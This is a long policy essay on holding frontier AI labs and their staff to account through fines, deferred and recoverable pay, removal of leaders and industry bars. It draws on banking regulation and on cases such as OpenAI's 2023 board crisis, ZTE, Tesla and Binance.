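At a valuation of $965 billion, a $2 billion fine would cost Anthropic's shareholders about 0.2% of the value of their shares. An employee with $10 million of shares would lose about $21,000, and a founder with a 0.5% stake would lose $10 million. If skipping a safety test raised the lab's value by 1%, the founder would gain $48 million, so even a guaranteed fine of this size wouldn't be a deterrent.

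Investors who later replace the money the lab paid don't bear much of the fine if they know about it, because they can pay less for their shares. This leaves existing shareholders with a slightly smaller part of the company. Customers probably bear little of the fine too. A one-off fine doesn't change the cost of serving another customer, and a lab that raised its prices to recover the money would lose business to competitors.

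Anthropic's shareholders would find it difficult to discipline managers who lost them money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to list its shares on Nasdaq, describes a special share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to any profits. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect and remove a majority of the board.

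A fine would reduce the value of the founders' ordinary shares without weakening their control, and would cost the trustees nothing. The trustees might still act on the information a fine gives them, since their job is to protect the company's public mission, but they would have no financial motive to do so. Employees will also get a special class of share with votes on a few matters and no economic rights, so their financial exposure comes only from their other shares.

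Staff can reduce that exposure by selling shares. OpenAI's current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Existing holders will sell shares in Anthropic's listing, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* says going public could let some employees sell equity they have earned. Someone who sells 80% of their shares before a regulator discovers a breach has only a fifth as much to lose from the fine.

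Damage to a lab's reputation could cost it more than the fine. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the reputation of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the risks to the business. Anthropic also warns investors that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That limits Shavell's remedy of compulsory insurance, because a lab that bought all the available cover might still be unable to pay for the harm.

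### When a fine could still drive staff away

The shares that labs give researchers typically vest over four years, so researchers earn them in instalments and lose the rest if they leave. To hire a researcher with $4 million of unvested shares, a rival has to offer $4 million just to make up for the lost shares.

Suppose bad news cuts the lab's share price by 25%. The researcher's unvested shares fall from $4 million to $3 million, so a make-whole offer costs the rival $1 million less. The fine alone would cut the price by only 0.2%, which takes $8,000 off the researcher's holding. For the fine to cause a 25% fall, investors would have to take it as a sign of something worse, such as an order to withdraw the lab's main model. The lab could then give staff more shares to keep them, which would pass the cost back to its shareholders.

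Labs have also made it easier to join them. In December 2025 OpenAI dropped a rule that made recruits wait six months before any of their shares vested. A loss of $1 million on unvested shares is also small next to the packages of $200 million or more that Meta reportedly offered a few researchers in 2025. A fine is more likely to prompt departures among staff who already have a good offer and are undecided.

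### What fines changed at Facebook and Apple

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, announced a $5 billion settlement with Facebook. It had accused the company of deceiving users about their control over their personal data, in breach of an order that Facebook accepted in 2012. The fine was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, a larger share than any maximum penalty in the table.

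When newspapers reported the amount on 12 July, Facebook's shares rose 1.8%, adding about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the fine. Investors had expected a large penalty since April, when Facebook set aside $3 billion for it, so the rise doesn't prove that they thought the money unimportant. They were more likely relieved that the FTC hadn't restricted Facebook's advertising business.

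The original scandal had briefly hurt the share price more. Facebook's shares fell about 18% in March 2018, in the seven trading days after reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. They recovered by mid-May. Facebook's workforce still grew, from about 35,600 to 44,900 people during 2019.

The settlement's conditions probably did more than the fine to change how Facebook worked. The company had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of new products and accept an outside assessor. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and could face personal penalties for a false certification. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it didn't change Facebook's business model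 or punish its executives. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the new order too, which Meta disputed.

Shareholders tried to make Zuckerberg and other directors and officers bear the cost by suing them on the company's behalf. The defendants settled in July 2025, during the trial, for a reported $190 million, less than 4% of the fine. A lab's shareholders could try the same, but this case took years, and a researcher who wasn't a director or officer would face little risk from such a suit.

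Apple's experience in Europe suggests that a small fine can have an effect if a larger one is about to follow. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million, less than 0.2% of its annual revenue, for stopping app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. The Commission also gave Apple 60 days to comply, after which it could add penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue, or roughly $50 million a day. Apple changed its European terms as the deadline arrived and then appealed against the fine. The dispute continued, with Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, calling the new terms "malicious compliance".

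The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties work in a similar way. But $10 million a day is 7.3% of OpenAI's daily revenue, so a lab close to finishing an important model might prefer to pay for a few weeks. The prison term for wilfully defying an order would give it a much stronger reason to stop.

### A company that European fines have not reached

The regulator also has to collect the money. Clearview AI, an American company, sells a facial-recognition search engine built from photographs it gathered online. European regulators ordered it to delete their citizens' data and imposed roughly €100 million in penalties, but it had paid none of this by April 2025, according to an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and its Italian partner IrpiMedia.

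The Dutch regulator imposed €30.5 million of this and issued four orders to end continuing violations, with further penalties if Clearview did not comply, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* puts those penalties at more than €5 million. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision unlawful and unenforceable.

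Clearview can ignore the fines because it has no office or branch where EU data-protection law applies. Heise's *Clearview* explains that the lack of an office or branch also divides the case among national regulators, each of which can fine the company only over people in its own country. A larger fine wouldn't help while Clearview has nothing in Europe that a regulator can seize.

European authorities have therefore turned to Clearview AI's managers. Aleid Wolfsen, who led the Dutch regulator, said it would investigate whether it could hold them personally liable, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. The campaign group noyb later filed a criminal complaint in Austria. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* notes that individuals could go to prison if convicted.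 Managers who never travel to Europe may still be safe, but those who do would face that risk even if they changed jobs.

Fines are much easier to collect from the leading American labs than from Clearview. The labs sell to European businesses and have offices in Europe, so they would lose far more by leaving the European market than by paying a fine of 3%. A start-up founded by researchers who had left a sanctioned lab might have no European customers or property. If it was still training its first model, a European fine could be as hard to collect as Clearview's.

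### How banks put pay at risk

A regulator can influence staff as well as the company by making part of staff pay depend on what happens later. After the 2008 financial crisis, many countries required banks to do this, because traders and managers had collected bonuses for profits that later turned into losses. British rules apply to "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions could seriously affect a bank's safety.

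A bank can take the money back in two ways. It can defer part of a bonus for several years and cancel that part if misconduct or a serious risk-management failure comes to light. The industry calls this malus. The bank can also recover a bonus it has already paid, which is called clawback, but this is harder because it may have to sue someone who has spent the money.

In October 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, loosened its rules on deferring bankers' bonuses. *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period to four years for all material risk takers, down from seven for the most senior. It also let senior managers receive their first instalment earlier. Banks must now defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that.

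Under the old rules, a bank had to hold back £600,000 of a senior manager's £1 million bonus, and the manager received none of that until the third year. Under the new rules, the bank holds back £468,000 and can pay it in four yearly instalments of £117,000. If a scandal breaks just after the second instalment, the bank can cancel £234,000, compared with £600,000 under the old rules.

The PRA based the four-year period partly on its own analysis, which found that in recent years banks had discovered 70% of adverse outcomes within four years but less than half within three. The other 30% or so emerge after the bank has paid the whole bonus, when it can only try to claw the money back. The regulators expected the change to help British banks attract and keep staff, since most other countries with such rules had shorter periods. The risk that bankers would go elsewhere had therefore weakened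 the rule before anyone tried to use it.

### Does deferral make people more careful?

The evidence on whether pay rules reduce risk-taking is mixed. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) cites a study which found that British banks contributed less to risk in the financial system after pay rules took effect, and a laboratory experiment in which malus reduced excessive risk-taking. But in a blog post about the work, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) wrote that evidence on how the rules affect pay and behaviour was still limited after ten years.

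Their own study of how banks adapted used pay data from six large British banks between 2014 and 2019. It compared staff whose minimum deferral period rose in 2016 with colleagues whose period stayed the same. Total pay rose more for the first group, which suggests that banks compensated them for the longer wait. Some banks had been deferring more of each bonus than the law required. This extra amount, initially only about 5% of bonuses on average, nearly halved for the affected staff. Promotions and other rules introduced in 2016 may explain part of the change in pay.

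The bonus cap, a separate rule that limited bonuses to twice fixed pay, had a clearer side effect. When bonuses came close to the cap, banks raised fixed pay, which isn't subject to deferral or clawback. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), which introduces a study of Britain's later removal of the cap, argues that nobody has shown pay restrictions to be necessary or sufficient to limit bank risk. That may be too strong given the studies of malus, but it is a fair warning against relying on pay rules alone.

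Job mobility may encourage the kind of risk that deferral is meant to discourage. In *Seeking Alpha*, Acharya, Pagano and Volpin (2013) model managers who don't yet know how good they are. If managers can't move, a firm can insure them by paying the weaker ones a little more than they are worth and the stronger ones a little less. If managers can move, rivals hire away the stronger ones and the firm can no longer offer this insurance. Managers who fear being exposed as weak then have a reason to keep changing firms, or to take risks whose results take a long time to appear. At a lab, a manager might publish impressive test scores and leave before anyone discovers that the safety work behind them was poor.

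### When a new employer replaces the lost bonus

Deferred pay also stops deterring misconduct if a new employer replaces it. Suppose a banker has £300,000 of deferred bonuses and leaves for a competitor. The old bank cancels the bonuses, and the new one pays the banker £300,000 to replace them, which is called a buy-out. Two years later the old bank discovers that the banker hid losses. It has nothing left to cancel, and the new bank has no reason to punish someone for what they did elsewhere.

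The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Buy-outs of variable remuneration* (2016) describes four ways to deal with buy-outs. Banning them would have put British banks at a disadvantage when hiring from abroad. Making the old bank keep a leaver's bonuses in place would have removed a reason to stay, and would have cost banks money even when no competitor had offered a buy-out. Relying on clawback would have missed any bonuses the old bank hadn't yet paid. The regulator chose the fourth option, which was to make the buy-out itself recoverable.

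Under the PRA's final rule, which covers contracts made since January 2017, the process works as follows:

1. The employee asks the old bank for a statement of their unpaid bonuses and gives it to the new bank.
2. The new bank can replace no more than the total on the statement, and it tells the old bank about the buy-out.
3. If the old bank later finds misbehaviour, a material error or a material failure of risk management, it sends the new bank a "reduction notice" for a set amount.
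4. The new bank must cancel or reclaim that amount, unless it has already done so.

In the example, the banker could now lose the £300,000 despite having changed jobs. But the rule binds only firms that the PRA regulates, so a banker who joins an overseas bank or a hedge fund outside its supervision can still keep the whole buy-out.

Employers might also abuse the rule to frighten staff out of joining competitors. The PRA therefore proposed that a former employer must act fairly, give reasons and hear the employee's side, and that it couldn't take money back because of a poor financial year.

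### Recovering shares from a lab's former staff

None of the frontier AI laws and bills described earlier regulates how labs pay their staff. Since 2023, Nasdaq has required listed companies to recover some performance pay from current and former executives if the company has to correct its accounts. The rule doesn't cover ordinary researchers, shares that vest only with time, or safety failures.

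A lab's vesting schedule resembles deferral but isn't tied to conduct. Researchers who leave lose their unvested shares even if they did nothing wrong, and they keep their vested shares even if a serious breach comes to light later. To copy the banking rule, a regulator would have to let labs cancel the unvested shares of people responsible for a serious safety breach and recover money from shares they had already sold. It would also have to require every other frontier lab to obey reduction notices.

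Suppose a researcher helps to hide a failed safety test, then gives up $3 million of unvested shares to join a rival that replaces them in full. If the replacement award cannot be recovered, the researcher loses nothing even if the breach comes out. A rule allowing recovery would create an expected loss of $1.5 million if the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the breach and can always prove who was responsible. The award would then no longer fully protect the researcher in the earlier deterrence formula.

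A notice for a fixed sum could recover too little, because lab shares can rise in value much faster than bank bonuses. If the $3 million of replacement shares grew to $30 million before the breach was discovered, a notice for $3 million would leave the researcher with $27 million. A notice for a percentage of the replacement shares would avoid this.

Labs might respond by paying more in cash, as banks raised fixed pay when the bonus cap looked likely to constrain them. Anthropic could afford this, but a young start-up could not. Responsibility would also be harder to prove at a lab, where dozens of people may contribute to a training run, than at a bank that records who approved each trade. Limiting the rule to those who signed off safety tests and release decisions would make it easier to apply, but would miss a researcher who gave them false results.

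Letting the former employer decide who loses money would be risky. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms allowed it to threaten departing staff with losing their vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, and it dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. A lab with similar power over former employees' shares could use it against whistleblowers or anyone who joined a competitor, so the regulator or an independent tribunal should decide instead.

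There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a regulator could track buy-outs more easily than in banking, though new and foreign companies would remain a gap. A researcher who leaves to found a start-up gives up unvested shares without receiving a buy-out, so there would be no replacement pay to recover. If the start-up succeeded, the founder's shares could be worth far more than the pay the old lab had cancelled.

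## Removing a lab's leaders

Dismissal can hurt a lab's founder more than a fine on the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he owned no shares in the company, so a fine on it would have cost him nothing directly. Dismissal would have ended his control over what the lab built. But staff who trust a leader may follow that person to a rival and continue the work there under the same leadership.

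No frontier AI law gives a regulator the power to dismiss a lab's chief executive. OpenAI's own board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but had to reinstate him within five days.

### Five days at OpenAI

A nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI, and Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, had no vote. Two of the six were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On Friday 17 November 2023, the other four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

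The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it (Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023)). Most of what is known about its reasons came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified about a report he had written for the others that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" (Piedmont Exedra (2026)). Helen Toner, another of the four, testified that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side before it voted and had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers (Field and Lopatto (2026)).

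By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to house the OpenAI team. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a competitor or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman negotiated with the board over their return. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, who had co-founded the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join them.

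In a letter that appeared on Monday, staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. About 500 people had signed at the outset, and by the end of the day 747 of 770 had, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Sutskever signed three days after voting for the dismissal. The chief executive of the software company Salesforce offered to match any OpenAI researcher's salary, and some of OpenAI's customers were approaching Anthropic. The board still seemed willing to test whether the staff would leave.

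The board gave way late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had tried to remove him, Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. According to *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023), their replacements, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, had a reputation for being friendlier to investors. Altman regained a board seat in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the affair for the new directors.

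### How firm was the threat?

Some signatories later said they were bluffing. Business Insider interviewed current and former employees a few weeks after the letter, and according to Wccftech, several of them never meant to join Microsoft and some felt pressure to sign. They considered Microsoft bureaucratic and expected to lose money on their OpenAI shares, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). The letter was ambiguous, saying first that the signatories "may choose to resign" and then that they would do so "imminently" if the board didn't give in.

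A pending share sale gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the offer was due to close in early December. Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was proceeding on the assumption that he would return. An employee hoping to sell $2 million of shares would therefore receive the money within weeks if the threat to quit worked, and might get nothing if they had to carry it out.

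Microsoft might have covered that loss. Its new subsidiary was to buy the shares of anyone who moved, at a cost of about $25 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. Gulf News attributes the estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders, while The American Bazaar attributes it to Microsoft. It comes to about $32 million for each of 770 employees. It isn't clear how many of the signatories knew about the plan. Their letter mentioned only that Microsoft had jobs for everyone, and staff later described a fear of losing money, which suggests that many didn't expect full compensation.

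The board couldn't tell how many of the 747 signatories were bluffing. If only a third had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, a third of its workforce, in a few days. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made the staff's threats much more credible and strengthened Altman's position (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary". So at least one signatory was trying to save the company, and his signature is little evidence of confidence in Altman.

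The directors had their own threat, which was to let OpenAI be destroyed. According to the staff letter, they had told its executives that this would be consistent with the company's mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*). A nonprofit whose purpose is to develop AI safely might prefer having no lab to having one it couldn't trust, but the threat only makes sense if the work stops when the company does. Once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, destroying OpenAI would have moved the work to a company with no such mission. Toner said the offer "changed the calculus" for the board. It had pushed r, the relocated share defined earlier, close to 1, where even a very determined board gains nothing by holding out.

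Few rivals could take on a lab's staff and resume their work as easily as Microsoft. It already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and ran the supercomputers that trained OpenAI's models, so the team might have been back at work within weeks. Another lab's work would probably take longer to move to a rival, though its staff could organize just as quickly.

### What would differ under a public order

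| | OpenAI's board, November 2023 | A regulator's order |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A short statement about candour | Usually written findings that a court can review |
| Hearing | None before the vote | Usually notice and a chance to respond, except in an emergency |
| Succession | Two interim chief executives in three days | Could allow weeks to find a successor |
| What staff can demand | The directors' resignation | A court challenge or help from politicians |
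| A rival hiring the leader | Allowed | Still allowed, unless the order includes an industry bar |

The staff might have split if the board had given better reasons. OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and Shear said it wasn't over a specific disagreement about safety. Employees were expected to give up their leader, and possibly a large payout, without a proper explanation. A regulator that published evidence of an executive hiding a failed safety test would have a much better chance of persuading them. But it could still end up in the board's position if its best evidence was secret, as it might be in a case about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

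A lab's staff also have less direct power over officials than over the lab's directors. OpenAI's directors were responsible for a company that couldn't run without its employees, and they could easily resign. Officials keep their jobs even if every researcher at the lab quits. They would still have to consider the lost service to customers and the gain to rivals, and the lab's investors could lobby the politicians who set the regulator's budget.

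A regulator could also choose when to remove a lab's leaders. If the OpenAI board had waited until the share sale closed, employees would already have been paid and would have had less reason to fight for Altman. They would also have had less reason to stay, since their unsold shares had tied them to the company. At a listed lab, staff can generally sell on any trading day once the initial restrictions expire, so no single deal depends on who is chief executive, although a fall in the share price would still hurt them.

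None of this addresses the last row of the table. If a rival could hire the dismissed leader the next morning, staff could choose to follow, as OpenAI's employees could. Barring the leader from working at any frontier lab would remove that option, although rivals could still offer the staff jobs.

In his lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and asked for Altman and Brockman to be removed from their positions (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), so it is unknown how the staff would have reacted if a judge had ordered the two leaders out.

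Not everyone with shares sided with the company. Twelve former employees had filed a brief in the case opposing OpenAI's restructuring plans. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. But all twelve had already left, and most had worked on safety or policy, so their actions are weak evidence of what a typical engineer would do.

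### Removals that authorities obtained

Authorities have forced out the leaders of several technology companies, usually through a settlement in which the company or the leader accepts the removal to avoid something worse. Tesla, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance all reached such settlements with American authorities.

ZTE admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American technology to Iran and North Korea, and promised to discipline the employees involved. The Commerce Department then discovered that ZTE had paid them full bonuses instead. In April 2018 it banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped.

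President Trump wrote in May that too many Chinese jobs were being lost and told the department to help ZTE get back into business. In June, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, accept a department-chosen compliance team for ten years, and replace its whole board and senior management within 30 days. All 14 directors resigned on 29 June, and the department lifted the ban in July.

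Removing ZTE's leaders helped the US government retreat from a sanction whose collateral harm it was no longer willing to accept. ZTE's workforce shrank from about 75,000 to 68,000 during 2018, but months without supplies could explain the drop, and there is no sign that engineers followed the old executives to a competitor. It is less certain how much the leadership changed. The controlling shareholder, which is partly state-owned, nominated the new directors, and the new chief executive, Xu Ziyang, had worked at ZTE for about twenty years.

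Musk gave up much less at Tesla. In August 2018 he tweeted that he had secured the funding to take the company private at $420 a share. The SEC said this was false, and on 27 September it sued to bar him from running any public company. Tesla's shares fell about 14% the next day, cutting its value by roughly $7 billion. Musk settled a day later. He agreed to step down as chairman for three years and pay $20 million, while Tesla paid another $20 million, added two independent directors and promised to supervise his public statements.

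But Musk stayed on as chief executive and kept about a fifth of Tesla's shares. Robyn Denholm replaced him as chair, with little visible effect on who ran the company, and by February 2019 the SEC was back in court over another of his tweets. Because Musk stayed, employees had no reason to leave. Leaders can also use the threat of leaving, as staff can, and Musk had reportedly threatened to resign if Tesla's directors pressed him to accept an earlier offer. Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman at the time, supported the settlement and noted that a company's future may depend on the skills of particular people. The SEC exists to protect investors, and Tesla's investors had just shown how much they thought they would lose without Musk.

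Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, resigned as its chief executive on 21 November 2023, the same day that OpenAI's board agreed to reinstate Sam Altman. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, paid a $50 million fine and later served four months in prison. Binance also pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Zhao's plea agreement barred him from managing Binance until three years after an outside monitor was in place.

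Customers withdrew about $1 billion in the first day, out of more than $65 billion that Binance held for them. Several executives had left earlier that year during the investigation, but no mass departure followed Zhao's. Richard Teng, a former financial regulator who already ran much of Binance's regional business, took over daily control. Zhao kept a majority stake, though, and it is hard to believe that he had no influence over the company. In October 2025 President Trump pardoned him, and in December Binance made Yi He, its co-founder and Zhao's long-time partner, co-chief executive.

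ZTE and Binance kept most of their staff partly because employees had no obvious place to follow their departing leaders. No rival had offered to rehire ZTE's managers together with their engineers, and Binance's Zhao was facing prison. Both companies also had insiders ready to take over, whereas OpenAI's first interim chief executive sided with Altman and the second had never worked there. An authority that wants to remove a lab's leader should probably first find out whether a respected colleague would accept the job.

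The same cases suggest that an order has to cover ownership as well as job titles. Unless it did, an Anthropic co-founder who lost an executive post could still have a say in how the co-founders use their majority of shareholder votes, although the trust that can elect most of the board would limit the co-founder's influence over the choice of a successor. At a lab where a founder also controls the board, replacing the chief executive might change very little.

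### Would lab staff side with a regulator?

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

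The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The letter's page listed 1,171 names a day after publication, and there were more than 1,300 by 4 August, according to Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

The share of the workforce that signed was far below the 97% who signed for Altman. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures with the number of people listing each employer on LinkedIn.

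| Lab | Signatories on 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The gap doesn't mean that the other 90% or more would fight a regulator. OpenAI's staff in 2023 were reacting to an emergency that affected their jobs and savings, while the signatories in 2026 were supporting a general policy. Trask also counted only the first day. People who didn't sign may not have cared or heard about it in time. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous.

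The letter is also weak evidence that its supporters would accept a sanction against their own lab. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so employees there could sign without defying their managers. The signatories were also asking for a way to slow every lab together, because they argued that a company that slowed down alone would fall too far behind. Removing one lab's leader might slow that lab while its competitors carried on. A researcher could therefore sign the letter and then, without contradicting it, help to bring back a dismissed chief executive, particularly one who had also signed.

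Lab employees have already opposed the government when they thought it was making AI more dangerous. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They were siding with a competitor, Anthropic, which the Pentagon had just designated a supply chain risk for refusing to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By October, researchers were also publicly criticizing their own companies and pressing executives to accept more government oversight, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

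Staff would therefore probably judge a removal by what the leader had done. An executive who had concealed a dangerous test result could expect much less support than one who had refused a government demand on ethical grounds. OpenAI is now more than thirteen times as large as in 2023, by the LinkedIn figure, so no rival could credibly offer jobs to everyone over a weekend. But a rival would need only the few hundred researchers who matter most to the work, and it could still make them offers that quickly.

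## Bars and duties that follow people to their next employer

The researcher in the earlier example gained $400,000 when the lab lost its licence, because a rival's offer more than made up for the researcher's loss on shares. An industry bar would remove that offer. Suppose the bar lasts five years and the best job still open to the researcher pays $300,000 a year instead of $1 million. The researcher would lose $3.5 million in pay and $600,000 on shares, so even a 10% chance of the sanction would mean an expected loss of $410,000. A bar would also reduce the relocated share, because people who can't work at any frontier lab can't restart the project at a competitor.

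Financial regulators have used bars for decades, but AI regulators have no such power. Financial regulators also place milder duties on the next employer, such as checking a recruit's record or supervising a group of recruits more closely.

### How American regulators bar people

Under section 8(e) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a bank regulator can remove someone from a bank and forbid them to work at any other. The person doesn't need to hold a licence for this to apply. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, can use the power against directors, officers, employees and controlling shareholders, according to the FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examinations*. Another manual, the FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions*, explains what the agency has to establish:

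1. Misconduct, such as breaking a law, running the bank unsafely or breaching a duty to it.
2. An effect: the misconduct damaged the bank or probably will, put depositors' interests at risk, or benefited the person.
3. Culpability, which means personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

At a lab, an engineer who skipped a test on a manager's orders might meet the first two conditions but not the third.

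The order has no end date. To work at a bank again, the person needs written consent from the regulator that issued the order and from the new bank's regulator. Ignoring the order is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. Resigning first doesn't help much, because the regulator can still start a case up to six years after the person leaves.

However, regulators rarely use this power against the most senior people. *The Banker Removal Power* (Lin and Menand, 2022) found that the Federal Reserve had never removed a senior executive of a major American bank, even though several of those banks had admitted breaking the law repeatedly. The culpability test may be part of the reason, since it is hard to prove that an executive several levels above the misconduct was dishonest or reckless.

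Brokers must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises them under the SEC. When a broker leaves a firm, the firm has 30 days to tell FINRA why. The public can look up a broker's jobs and offences on the BrokerCheck website.

| Order | Who can receive it | What the authority must prove | How long it lasts | What it means for the next employer |
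|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 8(e) order | Bank directors, officers, employees and controlling shareholders | Misconduct, effect and culpability | Until regulators consent to lift it | The person may not take part in any insured bank's affairs |
| SEC bar | People at brokers, investment advisers and similar firms | Usually a wilful breach of securities law, and that a bar is in the public interest | Often for life, sometimes with a right to reapply | It may not employ the person without the SEC's consent |
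| FINRA bar | Brokers and others at FINRA's member firms | A breach of securities law or FINRA's rules | Usually for life | It may not employ the person, even as a clerk |
| UK prohibition order | Anyone in regulated financial work | That the person is not "fit and proper" | Until the regulator revokes it | It must take reasonable care to keep the person out of the forbidden work |

Appeals can delay a bar for years. A FINRA case may go through a hearing panel, an appeals council, the SEC and the federal courts, as the SEC's *Proposed Rule Change To Address Brokers With a Significant History of Misconduct* (2020) describes. Even a bar has no effect during the first appeal. By the time the appeals end, the broker's registration may have lapsed, leaving FINRA without leverage to make the broker repay customers. Since 2021 a hearing officer has been able to restrict what the broker does while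 an appeal is pending, for example by forbidding sales of a product that the broker had misdescribed.

### Named managers and compulsory references in Britain

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. It began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting work and has a written statement of what they are responsible for. When the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can punish the manager if it proves they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It doesn't have to prove dishonesty, so the test is easier to meet than section 8(e)'s.

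Below this level, the firm must certify each year that staff who could do significant harm, such as traders and financial advisers, are fit for their jobs. Most other employees only have to follow basic conduct rules.

Before hiring a senior manager or certified employee, a firm must ask everyone who employed that person in the past six years for a reference. The old employer must disclose any breach of the conduct rules that led to discipline. If it discovers misconduct within six years of the person leaving, it must send the current employer a correction. Applied to AI labs, this rule would help with a researcher who hid a failed safety test and moved to a rival before anyone noticed. The rival could still keep the researcher, but it couldn't claim it was unaware of the earlier misconduct if the researcher hid another failed test.

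Leaving doesn't protect senior managers from a ban. Jes Staley resigned as chief executive of Barclays in November 2021. Two years later, the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him from senior roles in the industry over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime for senior managers had improved behaviour, though firms may be reluctant to criticise it to the regulator that runs it.

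### How often misconduct ends a career in finance

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) shows what American employers do when regulators don't step in. The study followed about 1.2 million financial advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. It defined misconduct as regulatory offences, criminal offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct.

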